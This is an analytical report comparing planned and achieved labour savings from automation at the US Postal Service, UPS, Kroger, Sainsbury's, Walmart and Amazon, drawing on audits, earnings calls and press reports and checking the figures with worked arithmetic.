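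The Inspector General's office estimated in *Postal Service's Use of Automated Guided Vehicles* (2023) that labour savings from the vehicles fell $105 million short. In 2021, only 26 of 368 vehicles met the 40-hour goal. In 2022, 93 of 389 made no trips and another 84 made less than one a day, so about 46% were idle or almost idle. The office's staff found some wrapped in plastic and others blocking off floor space. By May 2023, managers had removed 69 of the 233 positions and had stopped using the vehicles as a reason to remove more.

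The $298 million forecast covered ten years, but the auditors' $105 million estimate of unachieved savings covered only the next five, so comparing the two directly understates the shortfall at 35%. Managers had left 164 positions in place, or 70% of the planned cut, and 70% of half the forecast is about $105 million. The realisation rate, meaning the saving achieved divided by the saving planned, was therefore about 30%.

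Management blamed the pandemic. Parcels had filled the plants, and new equipment and layouts had made the vehicles unusable at most of the chosen sites. In its response, quoted in FreightWaves' *Automation underperforming for US Postal Service, watchdog says* (2023), management said there had been "little opportunity to achieve savings during the audit time frame". It also said it had stopped removing positions because of the extra work, not because the vehicles were idle.

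The Inspector General replied that plants in Nashville and Oklahoma City had overcome similar problems by keeping aisles clear, training staff on every shift and learning to change the vehicles' routes. Even so, Oklahoma City left 7 of its 20 vehicles unused. Both explanations can be true, and neither should reassure a forecaster much, because volumes and layouts are bound to change in most buildings over ten years.

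### Package sorters

The Single Induction Package Sorter took over package sorting that people had done by hand. The Postal Service installed 93 of these sorters between July 2021 and October 2022, after parcel volume during the pandemic exceeded the capacity of its existing machines.

A worker sorts 94 packages an hour by hand, according to the Inspector General's *Efforts to Reduce Workhours in Mail Processing* (2025). The plan for the new machine was 325 packages per work hour, which would cut the labour per package by 71%, from 38 seconds to 11. At the planned speed of 2,500 packages an hour, the machine would save about 19 hours of work for every hour it ran.

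The machines averaged 2,719 packages an hour from January 2022 to June 2023, and the Inspector General concluded in *The Single Induction Package Sorter Machine Deployment and Performance* (2023) that they were on track to exceed their planned return. This is the clearest success among the five programmes. But the auditors reported packages per machine hour, not per work hour, so the 71% is still a planned figure.

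Sorters at 33 of 108 sites missed the speed goal, but a slower machine did not always save less labour. One site used its sorter for packages that were too big for other machines. Employees had to lift them with both hands, which slowed the sorter, but local managers said sorting them by machine reduced manual work.

Idle machines were a bigger problem. In spring 2023, 21 of 90 sorters ran on seven days a month or fewer, compared with 4 of 85 during the previous peak season. The auditors questioned $38.3 million of spending on the 21 machines. Management replied that it was keeping them as extra capacity for the peak and for changes to its network. Machines needed mainly at Christmas take much longer to pay for themselves, as in the earlier payback example.

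An earlier programme added bins to sorters the Postal Service already owned. With more bins, a machine can separate packages more finely in one run, so fewer need a second sort by hand. At the time, workers were sorting more than 1.5 billion packages a year by hand, at a cost of over $250 million, or about 17 cents each. The first phase, which finished in May 2017, achieved its planned savings in hours. The second achieved only part of its planned savings because the finance department used an old version of the plan to set budgets.

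That explanation shows that the Inspector General counted hours as "achieved" if the finance department had removed them from the regional budgets in advance. Cutting the budgets puts pressure on managers to save the hours, but a plant can still exceed its budget. The machines' performance did not clearly improve either. After the first phase, both types of sorter handled fewer pieces per work hour than before, although together they finished more packages that would otherwise have needed another sort.

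The Postal Service tracked only one of its four performance measures for the first phase. The team that wrote the plan had handed the project to a different team, and nobody followed up on the other three. Management agreed to set clearer measures and track them, but objected to the auditors including a second phase that was still under way.

### The largest sorter

The Matrix Regional Sorter is a system of conveyors and scanners that takes packages directly from the truck docks. It began operating in Atlanta and Chicago in November 2023. The Postal Service expected each site to save more than $200 million in labour over an undisclosed number of years.

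The machine was faster than anything else the Postal Service owned, but slower than planned. The planned rate depended on packages arriving in a constant flow, spread evenly across the machine. In practice they came in waves, and some conveyors were overloaded while others had little to carry. Uneven flow is normal in parcel work, so a forecast that multiplies a machine's peak rate by its running hours will nearly always be too high.

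The sorter also created work. Belts jammed and crushed packages, and some packages circled the Atlanta machine more than 100 times. Between January and May 2024, employees at the two sites spent 61% more hours rewrapping damaged mail than a year earlier, according to the Inspector General's *Planning and Deployment of the Matrix Regional Sorter* (2024). That comparison includes other plants whose package work had moved to the two sites.

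Postal mechanics were supposed to learn maintenance from the contractor and take it over in March 2024. They weren't ready, so the Postal Service extended the contract at an unplanned cost of about $2.2 million. The contractor's hours also count as effective labour.

Auditors visited only three to six months after the machines started, so these may have been start-up problems. Management said it was too soon to change the speed goals, and that it was working to meet and then exceed them. The Inspector General has since closed all nine of its recommendations because managers took the agreed steps, but this doesn't show that the savings arrived.

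The Inspector General found in *Repair and Maintenance of Package Sorting Machines at Delivery Units* that the Postal Service also did not properly maintain the small sorters in its delivery offices. The Postal Service says these machines are 12 times faster than sorting by hand.

| Programme | Plan | Result | Realisation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flats sequencing | 280,500 pieces a day per machine | About 106,000 on 18 machines | Savings unknown; 38% of planned volume |
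| Driverless vehicles | 233 positions removed | 69 removed | 30% |
| Single-induction sorters | 2,500 packages an hour | 2,719 | Hours unknown; 109% of planned speed |
| Sorter expansion, phase 1 | Hours removed from budgets | All removed | 100% of budgeted hours |
| Sorter expansion, phase 2 | Hours removed from budgets | Part removed | Below 100%; exact figure not public |
| Matrix Regional Sorter | Over $200 million of labour per site | Below planned peak speed | Too early to tell |

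Averaging the last column would be meaningless. Only the driverless vehicles have a rate based on jobs that managers actually removed.

### Twenty-eight million hours

The Postal Service also plans its total work hours every year, which allows a broader test. For fiscal years 2022 to 2024 (each ending in September), it planned to cut 28.1 million hours from its processing plants and actually cut 17.3 million, or 62% of the planned amount. The table combines the Inspector General's figures for hours and mail volume.

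| Fiscal year | Planned change in hours | Actual change in hours | Actual change, % | Change in mail volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | −7.9 million | +3.1 million | +1.5% | −1% |
| 2023 | −9.5 million | −13.4 million | −6.5% | −9% |
| 2024 | −10.7 million | −6.9 million | −3.6% | −2% |

All 13 processing divisions used more hours than planned in 2022 and fewer than planned in 2023. Because the results were so uniform, they probably had shared causes. In 2022 the plants had unplanned work packing and shipping COVID-19 test kits, and in 2023 mail volume dropped sharply. In 2024, nine divisions went over plan, and managers cited growing package volumes and disruption from new regional centres.

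The Postal Service's recorded hours also rose that year because a contractor that had run transfer centres for it unexpectedly went out of business, and postal employees took over the work. The total labour needed to move the mail may not have changed. Management objected that the auditors hadn't allowed for the takeover, but it couldn't say how many hours were involved.

Most of the 17.3 million-hour reduction has no obvious link to machines. Managers mainly replaced fewer of the people who left. They also cut overtime from 11.8% of hours to 6.7%, and temporary peak-season staff from about 17,000 to 5,000. Automation is most likely to have saved hours in manual sorting, where they fell by 3.9 million.

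Some of the 3.9 million-hour fall in manual sorting would have happened anyway, because total mail volume fell by about 12% over the three years. If manual hours had fallen at the same rate, they would have dropped by 2.6 million, leaving 1.3 million to credit to new machines. Moving work off manual sorting therefore probably saved between 1.3 and 3.9 million hours, or roughly 1–2% of all the hours the plants used in fiscal 2021. Over the same period, maintenance hours across the Postal Service rose by about 0.8 million, although not all of that was for sorting machines.

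### When volume falls as fast as hours

The Inspector General's *Assessment of Postal Service's Network Changes* (2026) gives the longest comparison. Processing hours fell by 19.8 million, or 9%, between fiscal 2021 and 2025. First-Class Mail fell by 17% and packages by 10% over the same period, which would have reduced hours even without new machines.

How much of the fall in hours automation could explain depends on how closely hours follow volume. Suppose the plants' workload fell by 10%. If hours change in proportion to volume, they should also have fallen by 10%, so automation and every other change together saved nothing. If only half the hours vary with volume, because plants have to staff docks and machines however little arrives, lower volume explains a fall of 5%. The remaining 4% over four years is the combined effect of automation, plant closures, tighter staffing and slower delivery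 standards.

Results for separate kinds of work are more informative than the total. The shares of hours in the table come from the 2025 audit.

| Kind of work | Share of processing hours, 2024 | Pieces per work hour, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel processing | 20% | +23% |
| Manual sorting | 10% | +11% |
| Automated sorting of letters and flats | 18% | −1% |
| Mechanised sorting of letters and flats | 3% | −8% |
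| Other direct work, such as docks and mail preparation | 32% | −20% |

Parcel processing, where the Postal Service put most of its new machines, improved by far the most. Sorting 23% more pieces an hour means about 19% less labour per piece, which saves about 4% of all processing hours. But lower productivity in other direct work would add about 8% at constant volume. The machines may not have caused that loss, because packages have become a larger part of the mail and need more handling on the docks than letters do. Even so, losses elsewhere in a building can cancel out the hours saved at the sorter.

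The 23% figure probably also overstates the saving per package. It appears to count a piece each time it is handled, and the new network sends packages through more buildings. Package handlings rose by 11%, while the number of packages passing through the plants fell by 3%. These figures imply that parcel-processing hours fell by about 10%, and hours per package by about 7%. If we used the 10% fall in all packages instead, the saving per package would disappear, but that count includes packages that shippers took straight to delivery offices. These figures don't capture the shift of packages from manual sorting to machines, so the full saving on packages may be larger.

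The choice of 2021 as the starting year also affects the results. That year the Postal Service was running 150 temporary and other annexes, up from 98 the year before, to cope with pandemic parcels. Manual sorting looks better since 2021 partly because it had become so slow by then. Workers sorted 479 pieces an hour in 2016, 315 in 2021 and 349 in 2025. The public version of the audit omits the yearly figures for parcels, so it isn't clear whether the 23% gain for parcels is partly a rebound.

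Management agreed with the finding but argued that measuring from 2021 hides progress in fiscal 2025, when it says productivity improved and hours fell. It also says the Postal Service's finances, which have barely improved, would have been worse without the changes. Neither claim can be tested properly because the Postal Service doesn't have a savings target for each programme.

The Postal Service's ten-year plan, published in 2021, called for $40 billion of investment and projected savings of $22–31 billion. The 2024 update dropped those figures. Managers told the auditors that the estimates were out of date, that conditions change too often for long-term goals, and that they don't know how much they will be able to spend each year. They don't track savings by initiative. They have agreed to set a five-year schedule and to start comparing hours with a baseline by June 2027. By March 2026,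 five years into the plan, the Postal Service had opened 14 of 60 planned regional processing centres.

### Closing plants and slowing the mail

The Postal Service's most ambitious savings forecasts often had little to do with new machines. In the 2010s it closed plants and lengthened delivery times so that the remaining plants could spread their work more evenly over the day. Auditors found very low realisation rates, as FEDweek reported:

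| Programme | Planned saving | Saving found | Realisation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower First-Class delivery, 2016–2017 | $1.6 billion | $90.7 million | 6% |
| "Ready Now/Future" cost cuts, fiscal 2014–2018 | $1.9 billion | $339.1 million | 18% |

Government Executive (2018) reported that processing productivity fell by 14% after the Postal Service slowed delivery. Management claimed savings of $140 million from an earlier round of 141 plant closures. More than 40% of that came from property sales and lease terminations that predated the closures, according to Government Executive's *USPS Has Achieved Just a Fraction of Its Projected Savings* (2016). Management replied that the savings from slower delivery would grow over time, but the auditors rejected this.

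These rates shouldn't go into a forecast for robots, because closing a plant saves labour in a different way. When work moves between plants, the receiving plant is less productive until it fills its new jobs, and the losing plant has surplus staff. Installing machines can cause similar disruption, but usually within one building.

The two kinds of change are harder to separate after 2021, because the Postal Service installed sorters, merged plants and lengthened delivery standards at the same time. Slower standards give a plant more time to process the mail, which reduces overtime, so part of the recent fall in hours came from making customers wait longer. Auditors found no cost savings from a pilot that reduced trips to post offices and slowed delivery, according to Government Executive's *IG, regulator bash USPS plans to slow some mail delivery* (2025).

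### Would private firms do better?

A private firm with growing volume would probably have filled more of the Postal Service's flats-sorting machines, and could have moved staff more easily when jobs disappeared. The Postal Service has to deliver to every address six days a week, and for two decades it has been losing the letters that much of its equipment was built to sort. Union agreements limit how quickly it can move employees between buildings, and its managers can't count on next year's capital budget.

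However, many of the causes had nothing to do with public ownership. Crowded aisles, untrained shifts, skipped maintenance and uneven arrivals can occur in any warehouse. Private carriers also have unions, and their volume can fall short of plans. The sources are also biased in opposite directions, because auditors look for problems while companies prefer to publicise their successes.

The postal record is therefore most useful for judging which kinds of project are risky. The single-induction sorters replaced slow manual work in plants that already had too many packages. Savings from the flats machines depended on a forecast of mail volume, and savings from the driverless vehicles depended on plants keeping their floors clear and managers removing jobs. A private project that depends on the same things could also miss its target, even if its owner is better at cutting staff.

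## Did private carriers and retailers hit their targets?

Unlike most private carriers, UPS has published targets that outsiders can check. In March 2024 it gave investors targets for 2026 and 2028. By late 2026 it was closing buildings about two years ahead of plan, but was far behind on automating the rest and well short of its revenue and profit targets. It had also cut tens of thousands of jobs, mostly because it was carrying fewer parcels for Amazon.

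### What UPS promised

UPS's Network of the Future plan would close about 200 US facilities by the end of 2028 and move their parcels into larger automated ones. Supply Chain Dive reported that the number of automated buildings would more than triple, to 400. Only ten of the automation projects were new buildings.

One UPS target came close to measuring labour per package. The company wanted its average daily volume per US employee to rise from 51 packages in 2023 to about 59 in 2026, which would mean 14% fewer employees per package. The ratio covers drivers as well as sorters, and it appears to count a part-timer the same as a full-timer.

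UPS also promised to save $3 billion, but reports disagree on whether that was a yearly figure. GlobeSt (2024) and FreightWaves' *UPS to close 200 sort centers in modernization push* both reported $3 billion a year by 2028. The World Socialist Web Site (WSWS, 2024) quoted the chief executive, Carol Tomé, saying that UPS would invest about $9 billion over five years and that "in that five-year time frame, we will enjoy $3 billion of savings". Taken literally, that is a total for the five years.

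UPS's US package business cost about $55 billion to run in 2025, so $3 billion a year would be 5.5% of its costs. A total of $3 billion over five years would average $600 million a year, or about 1%.

The yearly reading makes more business sense. Tomé said half the savings would come in the first three years, so on the cumulative reading UPS would be saving about $750 million a year by the end. At that rate, it would need 12 years to recover $9 billion. This comparison isn't conclusive, though, because some of the $9 billion probably paid for things other than automation.

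UPS has since announced a separate $3 billion saving, which it expects to make in 2026 alone by closing buildings, cutting staff, vehicles and aircraft, and redesigning processes. *United Parcel Service (UPS) Q3 2026 Earnings* (Pham, 2026) reports that it had saved $1.8 billion by the end of September. Much of that is the cost of handling parcels that UPS no longer carries. Its US costs in the third quarter were about $208 million a day, 2% more than a year earlier, for 3.3% fewer packages.

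### Where it stood in late 2026

| Target set in March 2024 | Latest position |
|---|---|
| 400 automated buildings by the end of 2028 | 127 at the start of 2026, with 24 more planned that year |
| About 200 closures by the end of 2028 | 49 in 2024, and nearly 150 expected over 2025 and 2026 |
| 2026 revenue of $108–114 billion | $92.6 billion expected |
| 2026 operating margin above 13% | About 9.4% expected |
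| 2026 US operating margin of at least 12% | 7.0% in the third quarter |

The financial targets come from UPS (2024), and the expected revenue and profit for 2026 from trend.at's *UPS hebt Jahresziele vor Weihnachten an* (2026). All the margins exclude restructuring costs and write-downs. The full-year US margin will probably exceed 7.0%, because the Christmas quarter is usually the best, but it was only 7.7% in 2025.

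UPS made 49 closures in 2024, nine more than planned, according to the earnings-call transcript on Equibles. However, Supply Chain Dive described the 40 planned for that year as "sorts", which can mean a single shift in a building that stays open. The 200 may therefore include some buildings that are still open.

The count of automated buildings is harder to explain. If 400 was more than triple the number in early 2024, UPS had at most 133 automated buildings then. Nearly two years later it had 127. Yet Tomé said that UPS had installed new automated systems in 35 facilities over the previous year (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). Some of those systems may have gone into buildings that already counted as automated, or UPS may have closed some automated buildings or tightened its definition.

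With 151 automated buildings at the end of 2026, UPS would have to add about 125 a year in 2027 and 2028 to reach 400, five times its 2026 rate. Its 2024 targets also put capital spending at about 5.5% of revenue for three years, but its reported spending came to about 4.2% over 2024 and 2025. StatementDog's summary of the January 2026 earnings call, *聯合包裹運送服務公司 (UPS) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, gives 3–3.5% as the normal level in future. Unless UPS counts buildings differently, it will almost certainly fall short of 400.

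### A larger share of fewer packages

UPS is doing better on its automated share, which it reported as 57% in a September 2023 release. According to Supply Chain Dive, the share averaged 66.5% in 2025 and reached 68.5% by the end of June 2026, already above the 68% that UPS had planned for the year. Yamanouchi (2026) reported in *Georgia-based shipping giant UPS raises outlook, boosts quarterly revenue* that Tomé said in October the company was entering the Christmas season with "the most automated and efficient network in our history".

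But a company can raise this percentage without installing any new automation. Suppose a network handles 100 packages, 57 of them in automated buildings. If it stops handling ten of the packages that go through conventional buildings, the automated share rises from 57% to 63%.

In the last quarter of 2024, UPS moved 22.4 million US packages a day, 63% of them (about 14.1 million) through automated buildings. A year later it moved 20.0 million a day, and its chief executive, Carol Tomé, had forecast an automated share of 66%, or about 13.2 million. On those figures, the automated share rose by three percentage points, but automated buildings handled about 6% fewer packages and conventional buildings about 18% fewer.

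The next year looks more like real growth. Between mid-2025 and mid-2026 the share rose from 64% to 68.5% while US volume fell by 3.3%, so automated buildings handled about 3.5% more packages. Tomé said the increase in the share meant 337 million more packages. That figure is hard to reproduce, because 4.5% of a full year's US volume is only about 200 million.

### Are automated buildings really 28% cheaper?

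Tomé said in both January and July 2026 that a package costs about 28% less in an automated building than in a conventional one. If automation causes the whole gap, the effect on the average cost is:

average cost = *C* × (1 − *g* × *y*)

Here *C* is the cost per package in a conventional building, *g* is the gap and *y* is the automated share. With *g* at 28%, raising the share from 57% to 68.5% lowers the average cost per package from 84.0% to 80.8% of *C*, or by about 4%. The table shows what happens if automation causes only part of the gap.

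| Gap caused by automation | Saving from 57% to 68.5% | Further saving from 68.5% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 28% (all of it) | 3.8% | 10.9% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 7.3% |
| 14% (half of it) | 1.7% | 4.9% |

UPS hasn't made clear which costs it is comparing, but they can't be the full cost of delivering a package, which was $13.32 in the US in the third quarter of 2026. If the 28% applied to all of it, a package would cost about $4.60 less to deliver from an automated building, which is more than the work inside the buildings costs. WSWS puts the number of part-timers at nearly 200,000. If they average 20 hours a week, they work about 200 million hours a year, or 2.7 minutes for each of UPS's 4.4 billion US packages. At $40 an hour including benefits, that is about $1.80 a package.

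So the 28% almost certainly refers to the cost of running the buildings. If that is a fifth of the full cost, which allows for some rent and machine costs on top of the $1.80, raising the automated share from 57% to 68.5% cut the full cost by at most 0.8%, or about ten cents a package. UPS's cost per package rose by 5.5% in the year to the third quarter, mostly for other reasons. A saving of ten cents would be too small to notice in that figure, so the rise doesn't disprove Tomé's claim, but a saving that small would also add little to UPS's profits.

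The 28% gap in cost per package is also consistent with different cuts in labour. Suppose a conventional building spends $2.00 a package, $1.60 of it on labour, and an automated one spends $1.44. If machines raise the automated building's other costs from $0.40 to $0.60 a package, its labour cost falls to $0.84, or by nearly half. If the automated building is so large that its other costs are only $0.30 a package, its labour cost falls to $1.14, or by 29%.

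Automation probably causes only part of the gap. UPS's automated buildings tend to be larger and newer, while Tomé has said that many of the company's buildings are 50 or 60 years old. A larger building spreads the cost of managers, dock crews and rent over more packages, so it would cost less per package even without automation.

Moving packages between buildings further distorts the comparison. For example, a conventional building that handles 20,000 packages a day, with fixed costs of $16,000 a day and other costs of $1.20 per package, would cost $2.00 per package. An automated building at $1.44 would be 28% cheaper. If UPS then sent a quarter of the conventional building's packages elsewhere, the cost of each remaining package would rise to $2.27 and the gap would widen to 36%, although no machine had improved. UPS has been moving volume into its automated buildings in this way. It has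 also been closing its most expensive conventional buildings, which narrows the gap by lowering the average cost of those that remain.

The mix of parcels probably matters too. If conventional buildings handle more than their share of the parcels that don't fit on a belt, they will look expensive for a reason that new machines wouldn't fix.

UPS presumably started with the buildings where automation would save the most, so the buildings it hasn't yet converted should save less than 28%. The last row of the table is therefore a better guide than the first to the remaining 31.5% of volume.

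UPS's results in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, suggest how much a carrier can save by merging buildings. FreightWaves reported that UPS closed 15 sort centres there and reduced staffing, that workers handled 60,000 fewer packages a day as a result, and that the area saved $80 million. If that is a yearly figure, UPS saved about $5.30 for each handling avoided, several times what it could cost to sort a parcel once. Most of the savings must then have come from other sources, such as fewer truck runs and fewer buildings to staff and maintain.

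### Job cuts and the Amazon parcels

UPS decided to give up much of its low-profit Amazon business, and by mid-2026 it was delivering about 2 million fewer Amazon packages a day. In July its finance chief, Brian Dykes, said that over 2025 and 2026 the company would eliminate 50 million hours and nearly 78,000 operational positions "that were associated with that volume". FreightWaves' *UPS to close 27 additional parcel facilities in 2026* instead attributes the 2026 cuts, 25 million hours and 30,000 positions, to downsizing and automation together.

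The arithmetic supports Dykes. UPS gave up two million packages a day, or about 500 million a year, and cut about six minutes of work for each one. At 51 packages per employee per day and an average working day of five to eight hours, a typical package takes six to nine minutes. Losing the Amazon parcels could therefore explain every hour that UPS cut. Six minutes is at the low end of the range, which is plausible for parcels that often went to homes on routes the drivers had to cover anyway.

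Automation probably saved some labour as well. The automated share rose from 63% at the end of 2024 to 68.5% in mid-2026. If automated buildings use 28% less labour per package, that rise cut the labour inside buildings by about 2%, or 4 million of the 200 million hours estimated above. If they use nearly 50% less, as in the more generous example, it cut about 8 million hours. Either way, automation accounts for less than a fifth of the 50 million hours.

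The number of jobs also overstates how much labour UPS cut. The 50 million hours cut average about 640 for each of the 78,000 positions, or 12 hours a week, because many of the jobs were part-time and UPS cut some of them partway through the period. In full-time terms, the cuts come to about 24,000 jobs. They also include drivers, whose work sorting machines don't do. About 7,500 drivers took buyouts in 2026, according to MarketBeat. Bloomberg's *UPS Jumps After Sweeping Job Cuts Push Profit Above Estimates* (2025) reported 34,000 job cuts in the first ten months of 2025, which covered drivers as well as package handlers. Those 34,000 cuts were 70% more than UPS had planned, so the company easily beat its target for jobs, though not by using less labour per package.

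UPS's packages per employee seem to have fallen. The company had about 500,000 employees worldwide in March 2024 and about 460,000 in October 2026, a drop of 8%. Its US volume fell by 8.6% in 2025 and was running another 3.3% lower in mid-2026, for a total drop of nearly 12%. The headcounts are rounded and include staff abroad, so they can't give an exact ratio, but the ratio is very unlikely to have risen from 51 to anywhere near 59.

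The pay figures support the same conclusion. In 2025 UPS spent 1.1% more on pay and benefits than in 2024 but moved 7.4% fewer packages, so pay per package rose by 9%, from $8.48 to $9.25. Wages rose under the Teamsters contract, but by an average of only 3.3% a year. UPS also spent 22% less on transport bought from other companies, partly because its freight-forwarding business shrank. If UPS employees also took over some of the contractors' work, total labour per package, including contractors, rose by less than the payroll suggests.

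The Christmas peak still requires many workers. UPS expects to handle about 4 million more US packages a day in the fourth quarter than in the third. Estrada (2026) reports in *UPS CFO on the strategic overhaul behind a $22.9 billion quarter* that the company wants to hire 100,000 seasonal workers to handle them. That is 40 extra packages a day for each hire, fewer than the 51 per employee that UPS reported in 2023.

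### Why plans miss

UPS missed its targets mainly because it had too few packages. Its 2024 plan assumed that the US small-package market would grow from 84 million packages a day to 98 million by 2026. There was good reason to doubt this, because an earlier forecast of 108 million by 2023 had proved much too high. Fadi Chamoun, an analyst at BMO Capital Markets, told investors that $104 billion was a more realistic revenue target than the company's, but even that turned out to be $11 billion too high.

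UPS deliberately caused part of this shortfall by dropping the Amazon parcels. Its volume from small and medium-sized businesses, which it wants to keep as customers, rose by 3.7% in the third quarter of 2026. But a machine costs the same however many parcels it sorts, so in the earlier example of the eight robot arms, a quarter less volume delayed payback by a year.

The American grocer Kroger had the same problem and made it worse with its choice of sites. In 2018 it agreed to build automated centres with Ocado, a British online grocer that sells its warehouse technology, and planned to identify 20 sites within three years. It opened eight. In November 2025 Kroger announced that it would close three of them, in Wisconsin, Maryland and Florida, and take a charge of about $2.6 billion. Kroger had almost no shops in Florida, so nearly all of the centre's customers had to be new to the company.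 The usual explanation for the closures is that too few people near the centres ordered groceries online. Ocado's robots can pick an order with very little labour, but a centre built for a dense city can't make money if its vans have to drive a long way between customers.

Sainsbury's, a British supermarket chain, had enough customers, but the highly automated depots it built in the early 2000s to supply its shops were unreliable, and their failures left shelves empty. In October 2004 it wrote off about £260 million of computer systems and depot equipment, and hired 3,000 people to help fill the shelves. A failure like that can raise labour per package above what it was before, since the company pays for the machines and then also pays people to do the work.

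Walmart's programme has gone better, probably because its regional distribution centres supply shops that were already busy before the robots arrived, so the company didn't have to guess whether orders would come. In 2023 Walmart told investors that automated centres would serve about 65% of its stores by January 2026, and that its unit costs could improve by about 20%. By late 2025 the share of stores was about 60%, a small miss, though a store counts as served even if only some of its goods come from an automated centre. Walmart's decision in October 2026 to buy more equipment for 25 centres already in the programme suggests that the machines are worth having. The projected 20% improvement in unit costs is much harder for an outsider to check.

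A carrier can save money mainly by reorganising, as FedEx did. In 2024, FreightWaves judged that FedEx was cutting costs more tangibly than UPS, partly because FedEx had more duplication to remove as it merged its separate delivery networks under a plan called Network 2.0. A carrier can replace two trucks on the same street with one, but it can do this only once, and the saving is little help in forecasting what robots will save later.

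UPS probably automated fewer buildings than planned because it installed equipment slowly, rather than because the technology failed. It cut its spending, had fewer parcels to justify new equipment, and could meet much of its savings target more cheaply by closing old buildings. This kind of shortfall matters less to a ten-year forecast than Kroger's, because a delayed building can still produce savings, while a centre in the wrong place probably never will.

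### What companies choose to publish

Companies report successes more readily than failures. Suppose half of all projects achieve 100% of their planned saving and the other half achieve 40%, so the average is 70%. If companies publish 80% of the good results and 20% of the bad ones, the published average is 88%. Even a reader who checks every published figure would be too optimistic, because the unpublished results are missing.

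Large failures eventually become public because a listed company has to tell investors when it writes off billions, which is how outsiders know about Kroger's centres. A company that switches off a dozen robot arms at one site doesn't have to disclose it, and failures of that kind are probably far more common.

Companies can also choose which measure to report. In 2024 UPS gave investors its daily packages per US employee. Supply Chain Dive's 2026 reports on its earnings calls instead feature the automated share and the 28% cost gap. Both can improve while labour per package stays the same or rises.

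Figures that a company publishes for other reasons are often more useful than its claims about automation. UPS reports its pay bill and package counts every quarter, whether or not they make its automation look successful, and they put an upper limit on how much labour that automation can have saved so far.

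## How far has Amazon cut labour per package, and what does it plan?

Amazon has more warehouse robots than any other company, but it doesn't report package counts every quarter as UPS does, so outsiders estimate how many it delivers. Most of the evidence on its labour per package comes from two newspaper reports in 2025. The Wall Street Journal compared its package and employee numbers over nine years, and The New York Times obtained internal plans that run to 2033.

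### From Kiva to a million robots

In 2012 Amazon paid $775 million for Kiva Systems, whose robots carry shelves to pickers. Two years later the robots were working at its centre in Tracy, California, which shipped 700,000 products on a peak day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon robots speed customer orders but may lead to fewer workers* (2014). The Amazon executive Dave Clark wouldn't discuss the cost of the robots or the building, but said "we're very happy with the economics". The centre had more than 1,500 full-time staff and about 3,000 robots, according to CBS News' *Thousands Of Robots Help Tracy Amazon Fulfillment Center Meet Holiday Demand*.

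Press figures like these can't show a trend. Dividing 700,000 products by 1,500 people gives 467 per person. The centre in Kent handles a million items a day with 3,500 people, or 286 per person, which would mean that Amazon now needs 63% more people per item. More likely, Tracy's figure leaves out the temporary workers who came in for the peak.

Early on, when robots worked in 26 of its 175 fulfilment centres, Amazon said it had added about 300,000 full-time jobs since 2012, and that this disproved the idea that machines were replacing people. Job growth doesn't disprove that idea, because a company whose sales grow fast enough will hire more people even if each package needs much less labour.

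Amazon announced its millionth robot in mid-2025. *Amazon's HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans* (Koetsier, 2026) gives a loose estimate of well over a million, perhaps 1.5 million, by November 2026. The number of robots is a poor guide to labour saved because it counts a robot that carries a shelf across the floor the same as an arm that packs a truck cart all day.

### Packages per employee

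A July 2025 Wall Street Journal analysis found that the packages Amazon ships itself rose from about 175 per employee a year to about 3,870. JL (2025) reproduced the analysis on a blog in *Amazon's Warehouse Robots Will Soon Outnumber Human Employees*, and The Washington Times (2025) dates the figures to 2015 and 2024. If this ratio measured productivity, Amazon's workers would have become 22 times as productive in nine years.

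The Journal divided US packages by all of Amazon's employees worldwide, including office staff. It counted only packages that Amazon handled end to end, leaving out those that UPS or the Postal Service carried to the door. The 2015 figure of 175 packages per employee, less than one per working day, is low mainly because Amazon delivered few packages itself at the time.

Suppose a retailer with 1,000 employees ships 2 million packages a year. Outside carriers deliver 96% of them, and the retailer delivers the other 80,000 itself, or 80 per employee. Nine years later it still ships 2 million, but its own contractors deliver 80% of them by van, and it has hired 200 people for its new delivery stations. It now delivers 1,333 packages per employee, nearly 17 times as many as before, even though it uses 20% more labour per package in its buildings.

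The ratio excludes the contractors' drivers. Multiplying 3,870 packages per employee by Amazon's 1.56 million employees gives about 6 billion packages. If the 300,000 drivers who have trained for Amazon deliveries since 2022 were all still working and counted as staff, the ratio would be about 3,250.

The Journal's data set a rough upper limit on today's labour per package. Six billion packages divided among almost 1.2 million US employees is about 5,000 each, or 21 minutes a package if employees work 1,750 hours a year on average. The figure for warehouses and stations must be much lower, because the 21 minutes also include the time of office and shop staff, and work on packages that other carriers delivered.

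The Journal also estimated that Amazon had 670 employees per facility in 2024, the fewest in 16 years and down from a peak of 1,000 in 2020. Del Rey (2025) points out in *Amazon’s layoffs and leaked AI plans beg the question* that part of that fall came from adding small "last-mile" buildings, which need fewer people. If large centres have 1,500 staff and small sites have 200, the average falls from 1,000 to 670 when the share of large centres falls from 62% to 36%, even if no building changes its staffing. That is a big shift for four years, so robots or the end of the pandemic hiring rush may also have contributed. The Journal's analysis didn't include packages per building, so it can't show how labour per package changed.

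### The plan the Times obtained

The New York Times reported on Amazon's internal documents in October 2025, and apicciano's *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots* reproduces most of the article. Amazon's automation team expected the company to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027, saving about 30 cents on each item it picks, packs and delivers. Executives told the board in 2024 that they hoped to keep the US workforce flat while selling twice as many products by 2033. The Times reported that this would mean avoiding more than 600,000 hires.

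The documents also estimate that the automation programme will cost less than $10 billion, and that it will save $12.6 billion between 2025 and 2027. WHYY reports that Amazon values an hour of warehouse work at $29 including benefits, or $58,000 for a full-time year. If avoided hires rose evenly from zero to 160,000 over the three years, they would average 80,000 and save $13.9 billion in pay and benefits. That is within about 10% of the planned savings, so nearly all of them seem to come from labour.

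The 30-cent figure also fits if it is an average over the three years. At that rate, $12.6 billion corresponds to 42 billion items, or 14 billion a year, close to the number that Hudson and colleagues say Amazon's workers stow by hand. Thirty cents pays for about 37 seconds of work at $29 an hour, so with 1.6 items in an order, the plan would cut about a minute of labour per package.

The cost looks low, at $10 billion to avoid 160,000 hires, or about $62,500 each, a little more than a year's pay. The eight robot arms in the earlier example cost about $143,000, including installation, for each full-time job they saved. Amazon's costs should be lower because it builds its own robots and can reuse one design across many buildings. The team may also have been optimistic, since it was asking for the money. The Times reported that directors pressed executives in March 2024 to do more with less,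 and that by the autumn the projected cost had fallen and the projected savings had risen.

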